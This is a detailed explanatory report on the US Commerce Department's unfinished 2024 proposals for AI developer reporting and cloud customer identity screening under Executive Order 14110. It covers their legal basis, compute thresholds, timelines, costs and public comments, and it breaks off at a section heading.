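# The Commerce Department's unfinished rules on AI model reporting and cloud customer screening

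## How Commerce makes binding rules, and what the 2023 order asked of it

In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed two regulations on artificial intelligence. The cloud proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a very large AI model. The reporting proposal, published on 11 September 2024, would have made AI developers and the owners of very large computing clusters report to the government every quarter. Both came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls and surveys of industry, and carried out instructions in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. BIS had not finished either regulation when President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The only reporting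 requirement that reached companies was a mandatory questionnaire that BIS sent to AI developers on 26 January 2024.

A questionnaire took effect within three months, but two regulations did not take effect within a year. Much of the difference comes from ordinary administrative law and the wording of one section of Biden's order.

### Whom an executive order binds

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to government officials. It has legal effect only if the President's power to issue it comes from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress delegated authority, as the Congressional Research Service introduction *Executive Orders* explains (Richards, 2021). Orders with such backing can still weigh heavily on private people. Presidents have used them to set up the wartime internment camps for Japanese Americans and to suspend habeas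 corpus.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, which covers AI reporting, follows the usual pattern by placing every duty on the Secretary of Commerce (Federal Register, 2023). It mentions companies only to say what the Secretary must require of them. An AI developer that ignored the order the day after Biden signed it would have broken no law, because no official had yet used a statute to demand anything from it.

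A later President can also revoke an order with a signature, whereas an agency that wants to repeal a finished regulation must generally go through the same public procedure it used to create it. A Commerce rule completed in 2024 would therefore have been much harder to remove than the order behind it.

### From draft to law

The procedure comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) outlines it. An agency first publishes a proposed rule, which is not binding, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the text or subject of the rule and the statute that authorizes it. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reads the comments, changes the draft if it sees reason to, and publishes a final rule with its answers to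 the commenters. The final rule usually takes effect no sooner than 30 days later, and it then binds everyone it covers "to the same extent as a congressional statute", in the words of a federal appeals court in 1987.

Some agencies first issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which they ask questions before drafting a rule. Commerce issued one for cloud customer checks on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments, according to the draft rule that followed 28 months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

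Since 1993 agencies have also had to send their "significant" rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, before publishing them. This review happens largely out of public view. OIRA examines the cost-benefit analysis where the rule needs one, collects objections from other agencies, and makes sure that the rule fits the President's policy preferences. ATF's *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a ten-step outline from the federal firearms bureau, places the review before publication of both the proposal and the final rule. BIS classed its reporting proposal as significant, so to finish the rule it would have had to return to OIRA with a final text that satisfied whoever was President at the time.

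An agency can sometimes act faster by publishing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The Administrative Procedure Act permits an agency to skip prior comment when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it exempts military and foreign affairs functions altogether. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the reporting proposal, takes regulations under that Act out of the Administrative Procedure Act but still requires at least 30 days of comment and written answers. An official may waive this only by finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable, and then only for a temporary regulation, with 30 days of comment before any permanent version. BIS could therefore have issued a temporary reporting rule quickly, but only by making that finding and defending it if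 anyone sued.

Trump's order of 19 January 2021, the first to call for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, had already required Commerce to propose the cloud rules for notice and comment.

### The power to demand information, and the power over foreign transactions

BIS relied on a different statute for each proposal, and the choice of statute explains much of what each one contained.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President take steps to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the President obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In 2003, Congress added that this power extends to studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The words "or otherwise" allow the government to compel answers with a questionnaire,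 without issuing a new regulation.

Congress requires a competent official to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry first, and the government must be sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The government may not publish information that the supplier has asked it to keep confidential unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense, and an official who willfully leaks such information commits a crime. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its responsible staff face up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for any firm that can afford to train a frontier model, but the prison term is a serious penalty, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

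Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the President the power to send compulsory surveys to industry. The President delegated that power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce delegated it to BIS, according to BIS's reporting proposal (Federal Register, 2024). BIS therefore had this authority before Biden's AI order and did not need the order to use it. The authority did depend on Congress, which gives most of the Act an expiry date. In 2023 that date was 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

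The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), enacted in 1977, is the basis of most modern American sanctions and gives the President broad authority over economic transactions (Casey and Rennack, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The opening section of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the President to first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. Biden relied on an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared on 1 April 2015 over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities", meaning hacking from abroad, and did not declare a new one for AI.

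That is why the 2023 order's cloud provisions apply only to foreign customers, and why they cover AI models that could help with cyberattacks but not those that could help with, say, biological weapons. IEEPA would have been a poor fit for an American company training its own model in its own data center. Section 705 has no such limit, since it reaches any person who holds information relevant to the industrial base.

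The penalties differ too. IEEPA, as written in the U.S. Code, allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, even without proof that the violation was willful. The maximum for a $50 million cloud contract is $100 million. Willful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### What section 4.2 told Commerce to do

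Four of the section's paragraphs set out tasks, and a fifth, (e), delegates the President's IEEPA powers to the Secretary for the cloud provisions. The calendar dates below are counted from 30 October 2023.

| Paragraph | What the Secretary of Commerce had to do | Deadline | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | "Require" reports from AI developers and cluster owners | 90 days (28 January 2024) | Defense Production Act |
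| 4.2(b) | Define which models and clusters those reports cover | None; interim thresholds until then | Defense Production Act |
| 4.2(c) | "Propose regulations" making cloud providers report foreign training runs | 90 days (28 January 2024) | IEEPA |
| 4.2(d) | "Propose regulations" making foreign resellers verify their customers | 180 days (27 April 2024) | IEEPA |

Paragraph (a) covers companies that are developing, or show an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden's order defines this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers were to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

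- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protect the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the file of parameters that amounts to the model itself, and how they guard it;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company did about the findings.

Biden's order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting red-teaming results, but gave its standards institute 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was ready, developers were to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The list did not require companies to run these tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had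 to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

Paragraph (c) covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking to run their own software instead of buying servers. An American IaaS provider would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person used its machines to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and say who that person was. Many foreign customers buy through a local company that resells American capacity. The American provider would have to refuse to supply such a reseller unless the reseller sent it the same reports, which the provider would then pass on to Commerce. The order puts the legal duty on the American company in each case, and the foreign reseller would have to report as a condition of doing business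 with it.

Under paragraph (d), American providers would also have to make sure their resellers verified the identity of every foreign account holder, including those who did not use AI models. Resellers would have to record at least the customer's name and address, means of payment (including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet), email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer administered the account, with the date and time of each access. The Secretary could exempt particular providers, resellers or types of account, for instance those that already followed good security practice.

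### The thresholds in numbers

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. BIS follows industry convention in counting "multiply two numbers and add a third" as two operations. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data, and its size is the total number of operations it uses. Until Commerce defined its own conditions, paragraph (b) set the reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum every second, reaching that total would take about 400 million years. BIS wrote in September 2024 that this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

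A cluster is a set of machines linked closely enough to work on one job, and its size is measured by its speed. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in one data center connected by links of more than 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the run would take five weeks. Training a biological model at the 10^23-operation threshold would take less than 17 minutes at full speed. A cloud customer who rented a tenth of the cluster and kept it fully busy would cross the 10^26 threshold after 116 days.

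The interim test for cloud providers in paragraph (c) used the same figures but required both thresholds to be met. A foreign training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the 10^20 line. Under paragraph (a), either was enough. A developer who spread a 10^26 run over several smaller data centers would have had to report it under (a), but a cloud provider hosting the same run for a foreign customer would not have had to report it under (c). Paragraph (c) also had no lower threshold for biological models, which fits its basis in an emergency about hacking.

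### "Require" and "propose"

Paragraph (a) gave the Secretary 90 days to "require" developers and cluster owners to report, while paragraph (c) gave the Secretary the same 90 days only to "propose regulations" for cloud providers. Publishing a draft rule therefore fully satisfied (c), even though the draft placed no obligations on cloud companies, and neither (c) nor (d) sets a date for a final rule. Commerce published the cloud proposal on Monday, 29 January 2024, one day after the deadline. The same document covered the reseller checks in paragraph (d), three months early.

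A proposed rule could not have met paragraph (a), because it imposes no requirements. Ninety days would also have been very little time for a full rulemaking with two OIRA reviews and a comment period. BIS instead used section 705 to send its questionnaire to developers two days before the deadline. But a single questionnaire would cover only one point in time, and Biden had asked for information on an ongoing basis. To get that, BIS needed either to keep sending questionnaires or to write a standing reporting duty into regulation. It proposed the regulation in September.

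## The cloud customer-screening proposal, January 2021 to January 2024

Commerce began work on the cloud proposal more than two years before Biden's AI order. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Secretary of Commerce to make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. The order was about hacking and did not mention AI. By the time BIS published its draft on 29 January 2024, Biden had added requirements for reports on AI training and for foreign resellers.

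### The trouble with rented servers

A hacker abroad who wants to attack an American company can rent a server from an American cloud provider, run the attack from it and drop it soon afterwards. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) found that foreign hackers were moving to new servers and destroying the evidence before American officials could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers made this easier because, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, they generally do not track who their customers are. An investigator who sent the American provider a subpoena might learn only the reseller's name.

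On the day of the signing, the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (O'Brien, 2021) made the much larger claim that abuse of rented American servers had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at the security company FireEye and the software company SolarWinds. O'Brien offered no evidence, and the claim is hard to take literally. Three years later, BIS conceded in its proposal that it was difficult to establish how many attacks had exploited cloud services.

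Trump gave Commerce 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose regulations requiring providers to verify foreign customers and keep records of who they were, how they paid and where they logged in from. The regulations would also let the Secretary restrict or ban accounts linked to particular countries or persons, steps the order called "special measures". Commerce had to avoid unduly burdening providers and could exempt those that followed good security practice.

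Biden took office the next day. He soon reversed many of Trump's last orders but kept this one after a run of large-scale attacks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021).

### The 2021 questions and the 21 answers

Commerce missed the July deadline. It sent OIRA its advance notice on 6 August 2021, and OIRA cleared it on 13 September, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DOC Publishes IaaS Cybersecurity ANPRM* (2021). Commerce published the notice on 24 September and gave the public until 25 October to comment.

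The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) contained 15 numbered questions, several with many parts. Trump's order covered only foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell that a customer is foreign until it has asked, so one question was whether the checks would in practice have to apply to everyone. Commerce also acknowledged that foreign hackers can often supply fake names and government documents, and asked whether it should put more weight on monitoring accounts after they open than on checks at the start. It cited the Treasury's rules on how banks must identify their customers as a model.

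The 21 comments showed that most providers asked for an email address and a means of payment before opening an account, but otherwise collected different information. Many commenters supported record-keeping across a wide range of services. Others doubted that it would help, arguing that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. BIS noted that objection in its 2024 preamble (the explanatory text that precedes a draft rule). It did not answer the objection directly, but it offered an exemption for providers that monitor account activity.

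The comments changed the design in several places. Some commenters had asked for "risk-based" checks, which a provider can make stricter or looser according to the danger a type of account poses, and BIS built the program around that idea. It dropped the national identification number as unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity, even though Trump's order had listed the number among the records that providers must keep. Commenters who addressed foreign subsidiaries of American providers argued that covering them would exceed the order, and BIS left the subsidiaries out. Commenters disagreed about exemptions. Some hoped to avoid compliance costs by adopting best practices, while others called any exemption contrary to the order's purpose. BIS created an exemption with demanding conditions.

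Then nothing appeared for more than two years, and BIS's proposal gave no reason for the gap. During that time, the program that handled the order moved to BIS, in 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

Because the proposal was delayed, Commerce had years to consider the public's answers to its questions about customer checks. It had never asked the public about AI training reports, and had only three months after Biden's order to write that part of the proposal.

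### Which services and companies the proposal covered

BIS took its definition of infrastructure as a service from Trump's order. The definition requires that customers be able to run software of their own choosing but is otherwise broad. It includes free trials, single physical machines split among several customers, and machines rented entirely by one customer.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) read this definition broadly. It included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers; proxy services, which relay internet traffic; and services that translate website names into numerical addresses. Customers of these services do not usually run their own software on the provider's machines, so the preamble seems to go further than the definition. BIS excluded companies that only register website names, because they supply no computing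 resource.

The draft defined a provider as any "United States person" that offered such a service, including American resellers. The term covers American companies, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but not foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under another country's law. The draft left open whether a subsidiary that sold its American parent's capacity would be covered as a foreign reseller.

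BIS counted about 25 core providers in the American market, four of which dominated it. The proposal would have given all of them up to a year after publication of a final rule to comply.

### Checking customers

Every provider would have had to write and run a customer identification program suited to its size, its products and the risks it faced. An American reseller could have adopted the program of the provider whose services it resold.

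The program had to start by determining which customers were foreign. The preamble and the rule text differ slightly on what data providers would collect to do this. In the preamble, BIS describes a minimum set of data that providers would collect from all prospective customers, with verification only for foreign ones. The rule text requires the full set only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but it also tells providers to collect enough from everyone to determine who is American, and to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be. On either reading, an American opening an account would have had to answer some questions. Once a provider had verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the program would no longer have applied to the account.

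BIS proposed to treat a person as a beneficial owner of a company with an account if they owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. BIS did not define substantial control and asked the public what it should mean. Customers would have had to tell their provider when they added a beneficial owner, so an American company's account could have come under the scheme if the company later took on a foreign beneficial owner.

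The proposal would have required providers to collect, for each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the details that Biden's order listed for resellers' customers, including name, means of payment and the internet addresses used for each access. BIS added the places from which the customer would use the service. Business customers would also have had to give every name they had traded under, their country of incorporation and the names of their beneficial owners.

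The draft required providers to collect all of this before opening an account. The internet addresses used to access an account don't exist as records until the customer starts using it, so BIS presumably meant providers to collect those over time.

Providers then had to verify the customer's identity. They could use documents, other methods or both, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer really was. BIS did not specify which documents were acceptable. If a provider still doubted a company's identity after the ordinary checks, it had to check the individuals behind the account, including its signatories.

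The Bureau of Industry and Security also left most decisions about failed checks to each provider's program. The program had to cover when the provider would refuse an account and on what terms a customer could use one while checks continued, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. It also had to cover when the provider would close an account after checks had failed, and how a legitimate customer could correct a mistake. Letting customers use accounts during checks is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the draft, which has providers verify customers before opening an account. BIS asked for comments on whether to allow access before verification at all.

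The proposal would require providers to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document they relied on, and an account of how they resolved any discrepancy. They would have to hold these records for two years after the customer last used the account or the provider closed it, limit access to employees who needed it, and protect the records by encryption or similar means. This part would not require providers to routinely send customers' names to the government, but investigators could ask for the records.

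### Certification, inspection and exemptions

Each provider had to certify to Commerce every year that its program met the standard and explain how it verified identities and detected hacking and large AI training runs. It also had to give its total number of customers, describe its customer base abroad, list all of its foreign resellers, and state how many foreign account holders it had not yet verified. For those, it had to say how it would verify them and when it would cut them off. A new provider had to file all this before opening its first foreign account.

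Commerce could require any provider to submit a copy of its program within ten calendar days and could tell the provider what to fix. It could also carry out assessments, ask for an audit, and open a review of particular transactions under its existing rules for communications technology. BIS alone would decide whom to assess and how.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification rules if it first set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which would focus more on what accounts do than on who holds them. The provider would list red flags (signs that an account may be in use for hacking), look for them, respond to them and update the list as methods of attack changed. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director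 of National Intelligence before granting an exemption, and could withdraw it at any time.

Joining a consortium of providers that shared data on abuse would also have counted in an applicant's favor, as would helping law enforcement with forensic information. Both were formally voluntary, but a provider that wanted an exemption would have had a strong reason to do them.

The exemption did not extend to AI training, so a provider exempted for its abuse controls would still have had to report a foreign customer's large training runs.

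### Foreign resellers

As Biden's order had directed, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed placing the duties concerning foreign resellers on the American provider. A provider could start or continue working only with resellers that ran their own customer identification programs to the American standard. The provider would have to collect each reseller's information, file the reseller's certification every year, and give Commerce the reseller's written program within ten days of a request.

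If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to keep hackers off the service, the provider would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship otherwise increased the risk of hacking. Thirty days is a short time to unwind a contract that the reseller's own customers may rely on to run their businesses, and BIS asked for comments on the contractual difficulties.

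BIS did not know how many resellers the proposal would affect because providers treat that information as a business secret. The annual list of resellers would have given the government its first systematic count.

The draft rule had no procedure for passing information up through more than one reseller. Its coverage of such chains was also unclear. In the preamble, BIS defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has an account with an American provider and resells to others. That would exclude a company that buys from a reseller and sells on again, because it has no account with the American provider. The definition in the rule itself was looser and might have covered such a company.

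### Special measures and penalties

Identity checks apply to everyone, and a determined hacker may pass them. The special measures were more targeted. The Secretary could ban or set conditions on accounts from a foreign country where a "significant number" of people offered or obtained American cloud services for hacking. The Secretary could do the same to an individual foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct. The country measure was far broader, since it could shut out customers because of where they lived, even if they had done nothing wrong.

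Before acting, the Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and to weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. A country's record of cooperation with American investigators was also a factor. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension.

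The draft is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. The preamble gives 30 days after publication. One paragraph of the rule imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, and another says that no provider need act until 180 days after that. Trump's order had used 180 days as a waiting period after Commerce finished the identity regulations, not as a delay for these measures. The difference between one month and six would have mattered a great deal because the power was directed at hackers who replace their servers quickly.

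Violations would have carried IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties. They included failing to write a program, file a certificate or report a training run, and continuing to deal with a reseller that had no program. A provider facing a civil penalty would have had 30 days to object, and the Secretary another 30 to decide. BIS wrote that unintentional violations were more likely to lead to civil than criminal penalties, but it did not commit to this.

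### The AI training report

The draft's one section on AI would require a provider to send Commerce a report, naming the customer, each time it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. BIS defined a covered transaction as any deal that a foreign person makes, or that someone else makes for them, if it leads or could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with hacking.

Four examples show the scope of the reporting requirement. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train such a model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the recipient will spend them on such a model. In a third, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and the transaction becomes reportable when the company finds partway through that the model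 will exceed the limit. In the last, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, and has to report because it is doing the training.

BIS borrowed its definition of knowledge from the export-control rules. It includes actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A provider could not protect itself by declining to ask what a customer was doing with a very large order of chips. BIS did not write an explicit duty to monitor customers' work, but it came close by requiring the annual certificate to describe the tools a provider used to detect large training runs, which implies that the provider has such tools. BIS asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model.

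The draft did not settle which models it covered. It described them as models whose abilities could help with tasks such as finding software flaws, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) or spreading disinformation. It left the test for coverage to "technical conditions" that Commerce would publish later as interpretive rules, which an agency can generally issue without asking for comments. BIS suggested that the conditions might include the amount of computing used in training, but put no number in the draft. Until Commerce published one, the interim thresholds in Biden's order applied.

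Keeping the number out of the rule made sense because AI changes quickly and amending a regulation takes a long time, but it meant cloud companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would apply to. It was also strange for BIS to call its future determinations "binding", because they would be interpretive rules, which courts generally treat as explanations of existing law with no binding force of their own.

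A report had to identify the foreign customer in nearly the same detail as the customer identification program, including the person who ultimately owned it. On the training run it had to give:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chips in use;
- the policies for protecting the trained model's weights, and any security incident in the last four years that had exposed weights or source code or done other serious damage.

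The preamble understates the duty, mentioning only the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Much of the other required information is not ordinarily available to a cloud provider. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it would have to ask whether the customer lost control of a model's weights three years ago.

The provider had 15 calendar days to file, counted from the transaction or from when it had knowledge of the transaction. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to the provider, which then had to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could ask further questions about risks to national security, and the provider had 15 days to answer. The provider also had 15 days to correct a mistake.

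### One training run, followed through

Suppose that the cloud proposal has become law unchanged, with the interim thresholds in force, and a foreign AI developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the interim threshold. It rents 150,000 chips from a reseller in its own country. The chips are in one American provider's data center, linked by fast connections. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, the cluster's theoretical maximum is 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, which is also above the interim threshold of 10^20 per second. At a third of that maximum, a realistic figure, the training takes about 46 days. The parties sign on 1 March and training starts on 10 March.

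| Date | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | The developer opens an account | The reseller learns the developer's name, address, owners and means of payment, and verifies them |
| 1 March | The parties sign the contract, with the model's specifications | The reseller knows of a covered transaction |
| 10 March | Training starts | The provider can see heavy use of the cluster, but may not know who is behind it |
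| 16 March | The reseller's 15 days run out | The provider has the developer's identity and the details of the run |
| 31 March | The provider's 30 days run out | Commerce has the report |
| 7 April | Commerce sends the provider further questions | |
| 22 April | The provider's 15 days to answer run out | Commerce has the answers |
| 25 April | Training ends | |

If everyone files on the last permitted day, Commerce learns of the run three weeks after it begins and receives answers to its follow-up questions three days before it ends. If the developer had rented directly from the provider, Commerce would have had the first report by 16 March. Going through a reseller adds about two weeks, unless the provider itself knows about the run, which would start its own 15-day deadline. With an order of 150,000 chips, it probably would know, because a provider is unlikely to set aside that much hardware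 without asking what it is for.

Commerce could not have used the report to stop the run. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a license, approval or waiting period for training. The special measures depend on a finding about hacking, and a developer that has only trained a model has not hacked anyone. Even with such a finding, a measure published on 1 April under the 30-day version of the timetable would have taken effect on 1 May, when the developer already had its model. The government would have learned from the report who had trained a powerful model, on which chips, and how well they were guarding it, and officials could have acted on that under other laws.

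Suppose the developer lies to the reseller, saying it needs the chips for weather forecasting, and the reseller discovers the truth only on 1 June. The reseller then has until 16 June to report, but the provider's deadline for passing that report on runs from the transaction and expired on 31 March, before the reseller or the provider knew there was anything to report. This looks like a drafting mistake that a final rule could have corrected easily.

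If the reseller never reports, the provider must notify it as soon as there is evidence of the failure and ask for written confirmation that it has complied or fixed the problem. If the provider then finds that the reseller is still out of compliance, it must suspend service until the reseller gives adequate assurances. BIS set no number of days for these steps, though it allowed 30 days for dropping a reseller with no identification program. An uncooperative reseller could probably have kept its access to the chips until a 46-day run was over.

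### What BIS expected it to cost

BIS estimated that the proposed rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate counts only the 25 core providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

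The table gives the estimates by task, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. The $270,672 figure uses a 3 percent rate, which gives slightly lower totals.

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Running it | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
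| Updating it | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it each year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

Running and updating the programs makes up 84 percent of the high estimate, or about $93,000 a year for each of the 1,837 firms. These figures depend on guesses that checking a new foreign customer takes about 20 minutes and costs $39, and that each provider opens between 100 and 1,000 foreign accounts a year.

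The weak point is the guess that each of the 20 providers expected to run a new program will open 100 new foreign accounts a year. That comes to 2,000 for the entire core industry, which is very hard to believe of a market with four giant companies. A single provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts in a year would spend $3.9 million at BIS's rate, or 14 times the low estimate for the whole industry. The high estimate is too high because it applies the rule to many small telephone resellers.

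BIS also counted only the time of managers, at $118 an hour, and lawyers, at $157. It included no money for software, although a company that has to verify thousands of people and store their records under encryption would surely need some. BIS left out foreign resellers' costs because they would fall on foreign companies. It also left out any business lost to foreign rivals, which commenters had warned about in 2021. After the proposal came out, the law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* that American allies had announced no similar checks.

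The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that reporting a transaction under the AI provisions would take 20 minutes on average. That might be enough time to copy a customer's details into a form, but not to establish the customer's security practices and four years of incidents. Because so few training runs would have crossed the interim threshold, even a large error in this estimate would hardly have changed the total. The bureau put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

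BIS gave no figure for the rule's benefits, writing that it lacked the data to estimate the value of the attacks it would prevent. It argued that the harm from such attacks was undoubtedly high because so much of the economy depends on cloud services. It considered exempting small companies but rejected the idea, reasoning that attackers could use even a small provider to reach critical infrastructure. It invited comments on all of these assumptions by 29 April 2024.

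## Comments on the cloud proposal, February to April 2024

The comment period on the cloud proposal closed on 29 April 2024. Friedman (2024), in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, reports that BIS received nearly 500 comments. Its questions in 2021 had drawn 21. Business associations, civil-liberties groups and research institutes sent detailed comments. Most supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but objected to the proposed methods.

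Microsoft asked BIS to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024). Amazon Web Services raised security concerns. Industry associations also commented, and their filings overlap. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, signed a joint letter with ten other associations, at least three of which also filed their own comments.

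### Whether identity checks would stop hackers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order, the source of the identity checks. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, argued that the checks would work only if hackers told the truth about who and where they were. State-backed groups steal valid login details to pass for Americans. Others rent capacity as they need it, pay with prepaid cards and abandon it quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) that hackers could also avoid the extra scrutiny by recruiting Americans to open accounts, or by inventing American customers with American internet addresses.

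Several commenters cited a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers and warned that demand for stolen identities would grow. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, also quoted the committee's admission that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones. The committee's conclusion was therefore expert judgment, and BIS had no data to counter it.

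The best reply is that checks can help without stopping every hacker. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that effective programs would help providers identify potentially malicious customers. Even a customer who gives a false name leaves payment details and login addresses, which investigators can use to link attacks. BIS also pointed out that other industries already do similar checks. Voci answered that banks work under international agreements and common standards, while foreign cloud providers generally do not verify identities. That difference matters because a hacker whom an American provider turns away can rent from a foreign one.

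The Chamber, the eleven associations and the Institute for Security and Technology all preferred the exemption for providers that monitor accounts for abuse. The institute wanted to make it the normal route, with identity checks as the fallback. BIS could have largely adopted this approach, since Trump's order allowed exemptions. But the same order required the checks, so BIS could not have dropped them, and only a President could have met the Chamber's main demand.

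### The case for checking AI customers

The argument about evasion is much weaker for AI training. A hacker needs one cheap server for a short time, but a training run of 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks. A customer can't rent that much hardware with a stolen credit card, and the provider will normally negotiate the contract in person. A customer could still hide behind a front company, so the questions about beneficial owners would matter more than the name on the account.

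AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed in October 2023, shortly before Biden's order, that providers of AI computing power check their customers. They argued that cloud access is easier to control than chips already sold, because a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They wanted a threshold that would change with the technology and leave ordinary customers alone.

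Some of the industry accepted this reasoning. BSA (2024), a software association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, wrote that customer checks could play an important role if BIS aimed them at the most capable models. CSET recommended that BIS set a computing threshold, adjust it over time and work with allies on common checks. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a filing on export controls, CSET doubted that restricting Chinese companies' cloud access to advanced chips was worthwhile. It added that any such restriction would depend heavily on how well providers knew their customers.

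### Americans would have to prove it

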